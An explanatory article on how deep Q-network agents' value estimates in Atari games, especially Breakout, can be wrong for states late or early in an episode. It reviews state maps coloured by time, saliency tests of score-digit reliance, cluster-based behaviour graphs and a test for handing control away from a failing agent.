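# Finding errors in deep reinforcement learning agents' value estimates by when states occur in an episode

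## What does a deep Q-network estimate, and what is time within an episode?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Many agents rely on a prediction of how much reward they will collect from the current situation onward, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network makes this prediction. The prediction can be very wrong for a whole class of situations, such as the last stage of a long game, even when the agent's average score is still respectable. One way to look for such errors is to sort situations by when they occur in a run of the task, then compare the predictions and the agent's behaviour early and late in the run.

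Much of the work on this question concerns one kind of agent, the deep Q-network (DQN). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained it on seven Atari games. They extended the method to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

### Returns and Q-values

At each step $t$ the task is in some state $s_t$, the situation at that moment. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and a reward $r_t$ (a number) and a new state follow. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from its starting state to its end, such as one game of Breakout. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards discounted:

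$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, which multiplies a reward 100 steps ahead by 0.366 and one 500 steps ahead by less than 0.007. Their agent chose an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so 500 steps take about 33 seconds. Rewards further away than that hardly affect even a perfect estimate.

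The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$

Averaging the Q-values over the policy's own choice of action gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$. Either quantity is a value function. The highest Q-value that any policy could achieve, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

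$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. Q-learning, the older algorithm that the DQN builds on, turns this identity into a training rule.

$Q^*$ describes perfect play, which nobody can observe in most games. The value of the agent's own policy is easier to check, because an experimenter can let the agent play on and add up the rewards. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore defines overestimation as a predicted Q-value above the true value of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value.

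### How a DQN learns its estimates

A DQN takes a state and outputs one Q-value for each available action. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted Q-value and sometimes a random one to keep exploring. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the input is a stack of the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The stack contains no step counter, so any information about how long the game has lasted must come from the frames themselves.

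Each step of play adds a transition (state, action, reward, next state) to the replay buffer, which holds the most recent million frames. The algorithm repeatedly draws 32 transitions at random from this store. Random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames and mix older behaviour with newer. For each transition the algorithm computes a target:

- if the episode ends at this step, $y = r$;
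- otherwise, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$.

It then shifts the network's weights $\theta$ so that $Q(s,a;\theta)$ moves towards $y$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only at intervals. Without the copy, an update that raised the estimate for one state would often also raise the estimate for the next state, and therefore the target, so the values could diverge.

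Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. An error in one state's estimate can then spread to the states that lead to it. At the end of an episode the target is just the observed reward, but every earlier target includes an estimate. The training loss therefore reflects the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target, rather than the value error, which is the gap between the estimate and the true expected return.

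Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward during training to between −1 and 1, because scores differ widely in scale from game to game. They also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, although their test episodes ran for the whole game. A DQN's Q-value therefore estimates the discounted sum of clipped rewards up to the next lost life, whereas the reported score is the undiscounted sum of points over the entire game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that both ways of ending an episode were common and recommended ending it only when the game is over.

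### The Arcade Learning Environment and Breakout

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software framework that provides the games, which is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score. An episode begins on the first frame after a reset and ends when the game ends or, in the paper's benchmarks, after 18,000 frames (five minutes of play). The framework can also save and restore the emulator's state, so an experimenter can return to one moment of a game and play on from it many times.

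Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to counter this. With sticky actions, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The chance of a repeat is 25% by default in the current version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation.

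In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and each brick disappears when the ball hits it. Under Atari's rules for the 2600 cartridge, a brick is worth 7, 4 or 1 points depending on its colour, the player has five balls, and a second wall appears once the first is gone. Clearing both walls earns the maximum of 864 points. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), which colours a map of a Breakout agent's states by time, gives 896, the maximum for the arcade cabinet. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces above the bricks and destroys many of them without any risk of a miss. Under clipped rewards every brick counts as 1, so a DQN's value in Breakout is in effect a discounted count of bricks.

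### Several clocks

"Late in the episode" can mean several things. The table shows three states from two invented games of Breakout, one that ends at step 400 and one that ends at step 2,000.

| State | Steps since start | Steps until end | Fraction of episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short game, step 360 | 360 | 40 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Long game, step 360 | 360 | 1,640 | 0.18 | 150 |
| Long game, step 1,960 | 1,960 | 40 | 0.98 | 390 |

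Counting steps from the start of the episode puts the two states at step 360 together. Counting back from the end pairs the short game's state with the state in the last row, and using the fraction of the episode gives roughly the same pairing. By score, the short game's state is the earliest of all.

The number of steps since the start of an episode is known while the game is still running, but it measures progress only if something is happening. In Breakout, the step count rises even before the player presses the fire button to serve the ball. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, an agent that never presses it leaves the game idle forever and gets no reward.

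The number of steps left in an episode is known only once the episode is over. It depends on how well the agent plays and on what the experimenter counts as the end. For example, a state just before the first ball is lost is the last in its episode if losing a life ends the episode, but it may be an early one if only "game over" does. A time limit ends episodes at points unrelated to events in the game.

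Measuring time as a fraction of the episode makes episodes of different lengths comparable, but it groups together states at very different step counts. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took one "early" state at 20% and one "late" state at 80% of each of 10,000 episodes. The median episode lasted 632 steps and five reached the cap of 10,000, so "late" means about step 500 in a typical episode and about step 8,000 in the longest. They state that the labels refer to relative time and not to what the agent has achieved. *UniIntervene* (2026), a method for training robots, uses nearly the same fraction as a measure of progress. It labels step $t$ of a successful episode of length $T$ as $t/(T-1)$ and every step of a failed episode as 0, so two states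 at the same point in time can have quite different labels.

Game score follows progress more directly, though not always. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can keep scoring by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the aim. The score can also stay the same as steps pass, as when a Breakout agent's ball misses every brick. The number of bricks left is no more reliable as a measure of time, because it jumps back up when the second wall appears. Zahavy and colleagues note that only the accumulated score distinguishes that second screen from the first.

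Training time is how much learning the network has done, regardless of how far the current game has progressed. The usual training curves plot the average predicted Q-value on a fixed set of states against training time. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues collected those states by running a random policy before training began. Random play in Breakout scored 1.2 points on average in their tests, so the set can have included hardly any states with most of the bricks gone. A smooth curve of this kind is therefore weak evidence about late-episode states, which an agent reaches only after much of an episode has passed.

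### Blind spots, wrong values and wrong actions

A blind spot here means a region of states where the value estimates or actions are systematically wrong, but neither the training loss nor the average score shows it. Averaging alone can create a blind spot. Suppose 1% of the transitions drawn from the replay buffer come from late-episode states, and the squared error on them is ten times as large as on the rest. The average loss is then only 9% higher than if the error were the same everywhere, a difference that is easy to miss in a noisy training run.

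Wrong values don't always lead to wrong actions. If all the values are too high by the same amount, the best action still ranks first and the policy is no worse, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) notes. Errors can make the policy worse when they differ between actions, and Q-learning tends to produce uneven, upward errors because the maximum in the target favours actions the network overrates. If the errors are uniformly distributed between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target is too high by up to $\gamma\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ for $m$ actions, or about $0.59\epsilon$ with Breakout's four actions and a discount of 0.99. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states.

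To measure the overestimation in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues ran trained agents on six Atari games and averaged the discounted return that followed each visited state. By the end of training, the DQN's predictions were well above these averages. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, computes the learning target by choosing an action with the main network and evaluating it with the target network. This brought the predictions much closer to the measured returns. However, the comparison pools all visited states, so it doesn't show where in an episode the overestimation was largest.

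How much error an agent can tolerate depends on how far apart the values of its actions are. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions, against state values of about 15, for an agent trained with Double DQN on Seaquest, a submarine game. An error of 0.3% in only one of the two actions' values can reverse their order. Often the reversal does no harm, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. In a Pong example from the 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues, all actions have a value of about 0.7 while the ball is still on its way. Moments later, the value of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point.

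An agent's value estimate can also be right when its action is wrong. If an agent has settled into bouncing the ball forever without hitting a brick, a prediction close to zero is accurate for that policy, even though a better player would still collect rewards from the same screen. Bad behavior in some region is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent's value estimates are wrong there.

### Early plots of value over time

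The 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues plots predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumps when an enemy appears at the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back to roughly its old level once the enemy has gone. Their 2015 paper has a similar curve for Breakout. The predicted value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through the wall, and passes 23 once it is through. (With clipped rewards, breaking one brick now and another every sixth step forever would be worth about 17.) Both curves rise and fall as one would expect from the events on the screen. However, neither plot shows the actual return, so predictions that were several points too high throughout would have produced a curve of the same shape.

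## What does a map of an agent's states coloured by time show?

In 2016 Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben Zrihem and Shie Mannor of the Technion published a way to look at thousands of an agent's states at once. They drew each state as a point on a map, placed two points close together if the network represents their states similarly, and coloured the points by features such as predicted value or time. Mnih and colleagues had drawn a map of this kind for Space Invaders in 2015, coloured by value. Zahavy and colleagues used theirs to look for faults in agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A longer version of their paper, written with Nir Baram, adds automatic clustering of the states and a test of when to take control away from the agent.

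### Making the map

The researchers trained a DQN, let it play, and recorded 120,000 states in the order it visited them. If the agent acted on every fourth frame, as DQNs usually do, this is a little over two hours of play. For each state they stored the screen, the predicted Q-values, the action, the reward, the time, whether the episode ended there, and the activations of the network's last hidden layer. These activations are 512 numbers that the network computes from the screen, and its output layer turns them into Q-values.

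Two steps turn the 512 numbers into a position on the map. First, principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the researchers kept 50 of them. Then t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) arranges the states in two or three dimensions.

The colours show either recorded data or features that the researchers extracted from the screen by hand. For Breakout, these features included the positions of the paddle and ball, the number of missing bricks, and whether a tunnel ran through the wall. Red marks high values and blue marks low ones. To check which screens make up a patch of one colour, a user can click on a point to see its screen, then use two buttons to step backwards and forwards through the game.

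Zahavy and colleagues call the time feature "generation time" and number the states in the order they were visited. The colour could therefore show either a state's step within one game or its position in the whole recording. In the second case, two identical opening screens from different games would have different colours.

### What t-SNE preserves and distorts

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The method first converts distances between states into probabilities. If $x_i$ is the list of activations for state $i$, the similarity of state $j$ to it is

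$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is small where states are crowded and large where they are sparse, so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, often between 5 and 50. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and dividing by the number of states gives one similarity $p_{ij}$ for each pair.

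The method then gives every state a position $y_i$ on the map and computes similarities there with a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls off slowly with distance. A flat map has too little room to put all the neighbours of a 50-dimensional point at their proper distances, and the slow fall lets moderately distant ones move further out instead of crowding into the centre. Finally, the algorithm shifts the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

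$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

With 120,000 states there are about 7.2 billion pairs. The researchers therefore used the Barnes-Hut version of the algorithm, which treats distant groups of points as single points.

The mismatch $C$ grows a lot when similar states are placed far apart, but only a little when dissimilar states are placed close together. Neighbourhoods on the map are therefore fairly trustworthy, while the distance between separate clusters means little. The layout also depends on the random starting positions, and the algorithm can break a continuous series of states into pieces. Cluster size is also misleading because $\sigma_i$ adapts to crowding, so a thousand nearly identical screens can cover as much of the map as a thousand varied ones.

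A DQN's Q-values are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so states with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values. A map coloured by value therefore has smooth patches of colour whether the values are right or wrong. Time has no such built-in link to the activations, so when neighbouring points have very different time colours, the network has represented states from different moments almost identically. The agent may have returned to the same screen, two games may have reached that screen at different speeds, or the network may be failing to represent a difference that matters. Finding out which of these happened requires looking at the screens.

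### The Breakout loop

When the Breakout map is coloured by value, it splits into regions that match stages of play. In three of these regions the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and it stays in them until the tunnel is finished. The predicted value rises as fewer bricks remain in the tunnel and peaks when the ball can get through. Every path from these regions to the ones after the breakthrough passes through a single point on the map. Another region consists of states in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not just its pixels.

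Colouring the same map by time showed that the agent repeatedly returned to states with only a few bricks left. In these states, the ball followed a fixed path between the walls and the paddle without hitting a brick. The researchers concluded that the agent was stuck in a local optimum, meaning a way of playing that small changes do not improve. They show example screens of the loop but do not report how many games it affected or how long it lasted.

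The map shows how the agent behaved, but it cannot establish that the predicted values were wrong, because Zahavy and colleagues did not compare the values in the loop with the rewards that followed. For an agent stuck in such a loop, a prediction close to zero would be accurate, but a much higher one would be an error.

Such an error would barely raise the training loss. Suppose the network predicts 2 for every state in the loop. No reward arrives, so the target for each state is $0 + 0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, and the TD error is 0.02. The value error is 100 times as large. Errors in the value estimates could therefore easily persist in loops without rewards, but showing that one exists requires measuring the actual returns.

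In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) later saw a similar loop in a different kind of agent. They rebuilt Breakout so that an experimenter can set up any arrangement of bricks, ball and paddle. They then trained two agents, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million, with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy and a critic (a separate value output). The agent with more training had more trouble when the ball started out moving nearly vertically. It sometimes hit the ball over and over with the exact middle of the paddle and made no progress.

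Foley and colleagues also tested the end of a wall directly. They removed all the bricks but one and gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes to hit it, with 30 trials for each brick. The median time ranged from about 20 steps for the easiest bricks to about 400 for the hardest, with no obvious pattern across the wall. The agent with more training cleared many more of the bricks quickly, but was still slow to hit some. The researchers suggest that the slow bricks may rarely have been the last one left during training, or that the agents may have learned only to keep the ball in play, without aiming. The tests measured actions and scores, not value estimates, so they confirm that agents can be weak at this stage but don't show that their critics are wrong there.

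### When time and progress coincide

In Pacman the agent eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts chase it. Each corner holds a bonus pellet that briefly makes the ghosts harmless. Zahavy and colleagues plotted a histogram of when the agent took each bonus pellet and found that it collected them at very specific times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. They concluded that the agent had learned a route based on location.

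The map of Pacman states also separates cleanly by the number of pellets left. When an agent plays nearly the same game each time, a late step count, few pellets and a certain place in the maze occur together, so a change in predicted value along the route could reflect any of them. The Breakout loop stood out because time kept passing while the number of bricks stayed the same.

Seaquest illustrates how hard it is to identify a value error from a map. The player shoots enemies, rescues divers, and must surface for oxygen. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus, and surfacing with none costs a life. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. It never collected more than two divers and never entered the bottom third of the screen. Its predicted values did not rise when it picked up a diver or was about to refill its oxygen. This is partly correct,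 because an agent that never collects six divers never gets the bonus. But a single diver lets the submarine refill its oxygen without losing a life, so picking one up when oxygen is low should raise the value even for this policy. The map alone does not show which part of the flat estimate is wrong.

### The first and last states of an episode

Zahavy and colleagues explicitly report that the network predicted wrong values for states at the start of an episode, which formed small zones of their own on the maps. At the first step, only one of the four frames in a DQN's input exists, and the program fills the other places with zeros. The researchers suggested filling those places with copies of the first frame instead, and testing whether this helps.

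They do not give the size of the error, but comparing the predictions for the first state and the state three steps later, when the padding has disappeared, can reveal an error. If no reward arrives in those three steps, the correct value of the first state is $0.99^3$, or about 97%, of the expected value three steps later. If the two predictions differ by much more than 3%, at least one of them is wrong.

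An error in these states does limited damage. No state comes before the first state of an episode, so bootstrapping cannot pass the error further back. The error can affect other states only through the network's shared weights.

Terminal states, by contrast, gathered in a single zone in each game. Zahavy and colleagues read this as evidence that the network handles them properly. But terminal screens also look alike, so the network could group them by appearance. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine turns black and white, changes into drops, and then vanishes. The grouping therefore does not show that the predicted values are accurate.

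### Score digits and the second wall

Zahavy and colleagues also asked why Breakout agents did so badly after clearing the first wall. The best agents of the time scored around 450 points. Only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first, so if a network had learned to rely on the score digits, its predictions might not generalize to the second wall.

The explanation is plausible because the digits are a useful clue during the first wall. The score rises as bricks disappear, so a network can use either the score or the remaining bricks to predict how many rewards are left. When the second wall appears, the score is higher than ever but the screen is full of bricks again, so a network that relied on the digits would predict too little reward.

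The evidence came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Zahavy and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted value with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In several games, the maps highlighted the score digits. They proposed training an agent that cannot see the digits but did not report doing so.

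The paper's limit of 448 points for a wall and its maximum score of 896 come from the arcade version of the game, and the conference version of the paper links to the arcade cabinet's manual. The manual describes a wall of eight rows with 14 bricks each. Two rows are worth 1 point a brick, two are worth 3, two are worth 5 and two are worth 7, for a total of 448 points. On the Atari 2600 version that the agents played, a wall is worth 432 points, half of the maximum of 864.

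With the correction, the failure on the second wall is slightly less complete. An average of 450 is 18 points more than one wall is worth, whereas the paper's figures would leave only 2. But a typical game may not have ended near the average. Some games may have stopped before the first wall was cleared, perhaps in a loop with a few bricks left, while others went well into the second. The average also doesn't show why the agent does badly on the second wall. It may rely on the digits, or it may lack practice, since an agent that seldom reaches the second wall has few transitions from it in the replay buffer. Another possible cause is interference, in which learning about one stage of the game spoils the estimates for another.

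### Do saliency claims survive a test?

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and such changes often produce images that could never occur in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found that maps made from gradients were hard to interpret, so they instead blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy or the predicted value changed.

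Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method by planting a shortcut. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely action. Control networks saw random values in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed that only the first group relied on the planted pixels. Saliency can therefore expose a shortcut that the experimenter already knows about, though it is harder to work backwards from a highlighted region to an explanation.

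In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that earlier papers had based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents. Only three came with additional experimental evidence, and the claim about Breakout's score digits was not one of them. Atrey and colleagues also singled out a remark by Zahavy and colleagues that the Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because no experiment could clearly refute it.

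Atrey and colleagues then used ToyBox to change the game. In one test, they mirrored or shifted the bricks on a Breakout screen where the tunnel was highlighted. If the agent had learned to recognise and aim at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. The highlight did not follow the tunnel reliably, and it depended heavily on the tunnel's position. Foley and colleagues had found something similar by studying agents' behaviour. When they left a single brick blocking a tunnel, the agents kept sending the ball to their preferred part of the screen, wherever the tunnel was.

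Atrey and colleagues also tested the score display in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pacman, where the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They changed only the display, by resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its play. Yet the saliency of the digits stayed nearly the same. For the saliency maps that masked whole objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

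The Amidar result supports half of the argument about Breakout, because it shows that an agent's play can depend on the score display even though the display has no effect on the game. It weakens the other half, because the strength of the highlight is a poor guide to how much the agent's play depends on the display. Some of the harm may also come from giving the network combinations of score and screen that did not occur in its training.

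The experiment closest to the one Zahavy and colleagues proposed used Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player runs through levels from left to right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that saliency maps highlighted the score and timer in the corner of the screen. They then trained an agent that saw only the score and timer, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. It could do this because each level always plays out the same way, so the display changes predictably as the agent progresses.

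Song and colleagues also blacked out the display and trained on the rest of the screen. The average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between training runs. Relying on the display had therefore measurably reduced rewards, but the gain was only about 10%, so most of the difficulty with new levels had other causes. The experiment measured rewards, so it doesn't show how much the value estimates improved.

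Networks that learn to predict the immediate reward have the same weakness. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that such networks used the score display in Atari games, and recommends removing it when testing reward-learning methods. In Seaquest, the predictions became quite noisy without the display. Even so, an agent trained on them earned roughly the same real score as one trained with the display in place, so heavy reliance on the digits does not always lead to bad play.

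### How later agents do on the second wall

Many later agents score well beyond 432, so the second wall is not a general barrier for deep reinforcement learning. Three papers report the averages in the table:

- *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares PPO, Dreamer and MuZero after 200 million steps. Dreamer and MuZero both learn a model of the game.
- *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero and compares it with Ape-X and R2D2, two descendants of the DQN.
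- *Agent57* (2020) covers Agent57, which adds a drive to explore, and a variant of R2D2.

A game that never scores on the second wall ends with at most 432 points, and no game can exceed 864. If the average score is above 432, we can therefore use it to calculate the minimum share of games that scored on the second wall.

| Agent | Average Breakout score | Minimum share of games scoring on the second wall |
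|---|---|---|
| PPO, 200 million steps | 299 | 0% |
| Dreamer, 200 million steps | 384 | 0% |
| Agent57 | 790 | 83% |
| MuZero, 200 million steps | 799 | 85% |
| Ape-X | 801 | 85% |
| R2D2 | 838 | 94% |
| R2D2 (Bandit) | 863.9 | over 99% |
| MuZero, 2019 paper | 864 | 100% |

By the same calculation, the 2016 average of 450 requires points from the second wall in only about 4% of games. PPO and Dreamer may also have reached the second wall in some games, but their averages don't show whether they did.

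More training alone can raise scores substantially. The PPO agents that Foley and colleagues trained in ToyBox averaged 407 points after 10 million steps and 777 after 50 million. ToyBox's screen looks almost the same as the original, and its second wall is identical to the first, so the agents improved without the score being hidden. This fits the view that early agents had too little practice on the second wall. The agents may still have relied on the score digits, because an agent with enough practice can also learn what a high score together with a full wall means.

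Clearing the second wall does not require any new skill either. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes an agent without a neural network. It receives the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, its own last action, and a signal when it scores or loses a life, but no information about the bricks or the score display. The agent first stored games played by a hand-written program, then continued to learn from its own play. It averaged 787 points over 100 games, and its best game reached the full 864. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, a coding model (GPT-5.4, through OpenAI's Codex) wrote rules for playing Breakout, also without a neural network, and improved their score from 387 points to 864 over a few rounds of revision.

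A poor late-game score does not necessarily mean that an agent's value estimates are wrong. Kolonin's hand-written program knew the rules, received the positions of the ball and paddle, and had no value function, yet it averaged only 553 points, with a best game of 856. Kolonin attributes the missing points to a quirk of the emulated game, in which the paddle does not behave as expected near the right-hand wall.

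## How can failure regions be located without reading the map by eye?

Reading a map of states by eye is slow and takes experience. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor published this method in 2016 and called it tedious the same year in *Visualizing Dynamics*. In *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023), most of the machine learning experts who were given such a map could only partly relate positions on it to situations in the game, and they needed a detailed explanation to do so. A program can take over some of the work by grouping states, searching for known patterns of behaviour, comparing agents, or generating the situations of interest.

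### From a map to a graph

Zahavy and colleagues automated the reading of the map with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their SAMDP shrinks this model by replacing the 120,000 recorded states with 15 to 25 clusters, and single actions with moves between clusters.

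Each state enters the calculation as three numbers: its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and its predicted value, all rescaled to the same spread. K-means clustering then alternates between assigning every state to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its states. Ordinary K-means ignores the order of the states. Zahavy and colleagues instead assign a state $x_t$ together with the $w$ states before it and the $w$ states after it, choosing the centre $\mu_i$ that is closest to the whole window:

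$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

The sum equals the window's spread around its own average plus $2w+1$ times the squared distance from that average to $\mu_i$. The spread is the same for every centre, so only the average affects the choice of cluster, and the rule amounts to smoothing the agent's path across the map before clustering it. A state that jumps to another part of the map for a single step stays in the same cluster as the states just before and after it. But smoothing can hide brief problems. The padded states at the start of an episode last only three steps, so a wide window could put them in the same cluster as the states that follow.

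The program then treats every move from one cluster to another as a "skill", regardless of the agent's actions along the way. It records each skill's average length, the average discounted reward collected during it, and the probability that the agent goes to cluster $j$ when it leaves cluster $i$. Although the game is deterministic, one cluster can lead to several others because it can contain different situations. Zahavy and colleagues ignore moves shorter than two steps and drop transitions with a probability below 0.1. This keeps the graph readable, but it also removes rare failures, such as one that follows 5% of departures from a cluster.

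K-means starts from random centres, so each run gives a different graph. The researchers built many, with 15 to 25 clusters and values of $w$ from 1 to 7, and ranked them by four criteria:

- value error, the relative difference between the values that the graph implies and the DQN's own predictions, averaged within each cluster;
- inertia, the total squared distance between the states and their cluster centres;
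- intensity factor, the number of transitions out of clusters relative to those inside them, which is low when skills last long;
- entropy, which is low when the agent nearly always leaves a cluster for the same next one.

The final model was chosen by taking the top model from each of the four rankings, then the top two, and so on until one model appeared in all four lists. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better. However, none of the criteria measures how well a graph separates good play from bad.

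For Breakout, the graph recovered most of the stages that the researchers had identified by hand. In the earlier version by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, one cluster with a single main exit corresponded to digging the tunnel, while clusters with many exits had blurred average screens and no clear purpose. A loop can appear in the graph as a cycle of arrows, but if the whole loop falls inside one cluster, the only sign of it is a long stay in that cluster.

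### The value of a cluster

The graph also gives a value for each cluster, calculated from observed rewards. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of going from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, $R_{ij}$ the discounted reward on the way, and $k_{ij}$ the number of steps it takes. The value of cluster $i$ is the reward on the way to the next cluster plus the discounted value of that cluster:

$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} v_j\right)$$

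Writing $r_i = \sum_j P_{ij} R_{ij}$ and $M_{ij} = \gamma^{k_{ij}} P_{ij}$ turns this into $v = r + Mv$. Moving $Mv$ to the left gives $(I - M)v = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$v = (I - M)^{-1} r = r + Mr + M^2 r + \dots$$

Both papers instead print the formula with a plus sign, $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$. This makes the series $r - Mr + M^2 r - \dots$, which subtracts the rewards of every second move. Suppose an agent alternates between two clusters forever, earns 1 on each move, and $\gamma^k$ is 0.9. The correct value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, but the printed formula gives $1/1.9$, or about 0.53. Zahavy and colleagues found the graph's values very similar to the DQN's predictions, so the plus sign is probably a misprint rather than a mistake in their calculations.

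They used this comparison to judge the graph, but it could also be used to judge the network. A cluster where the DQN predicts much more than the observed rewards imply may contain a value error, but the gap could also come from the graph, which assumes that every state in a cluster has the same future. If a cluster mixes early Breakout screens that have many bricks with late ones that have few, the graph counts rewards for bricks that are already gone when it values the late screens. Clustering by predicted value can make this worse because it can group states that deserve a high value with states that the DQN overestimates.

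### The hand-over test

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether they could use the graph to predict when an agent was about to do badly, so that a human or another program could take over. They called this the "eject button". They built the graph from 100 runs of the game and estimated two further sets of transition probabilities, one from the highest-scoring runs and one from the lowest-scoring. They then followed 60 new runs, assigned each state to its nearest cluster, and stopped a run once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring runs.

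The average score of the runs that were never stopped was higher than the average of all 60 runs by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. These gains reflect the detection of low-scoring runs rather than better play, because nobody took over the stopped runs. For example, if half of the runs score 64 and the other half 136, discarding the low half raises the average from 100 to 136, a gain of 36%. The figures also don't show whether the warning came early enough to help, because stopping a bad run one step before it ends raises the average as much as stopping it halfway through.

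The test is also poorly suited to finding failures late in an episode. In Breakout, only runs that have gone well reach a screen with few bricks left, so the transitions there are typical of the high-scoring group, and an agent stuck in a loop there could still look successful.

### Graphs of behaviour since 2025

The recent method closest to the SAMDP comes from robotics. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) analyse robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations and have no value function. They average the network's activations over a sliding window, the same kind of smoothing as in the SAMDP, and cluster the results with K-means. Their graph adds a start node and two end nodes, success and failure. Each cluster has a success rate, the share of runs passing through it that ended in success, and a user can click on the cluster to watch those runs.

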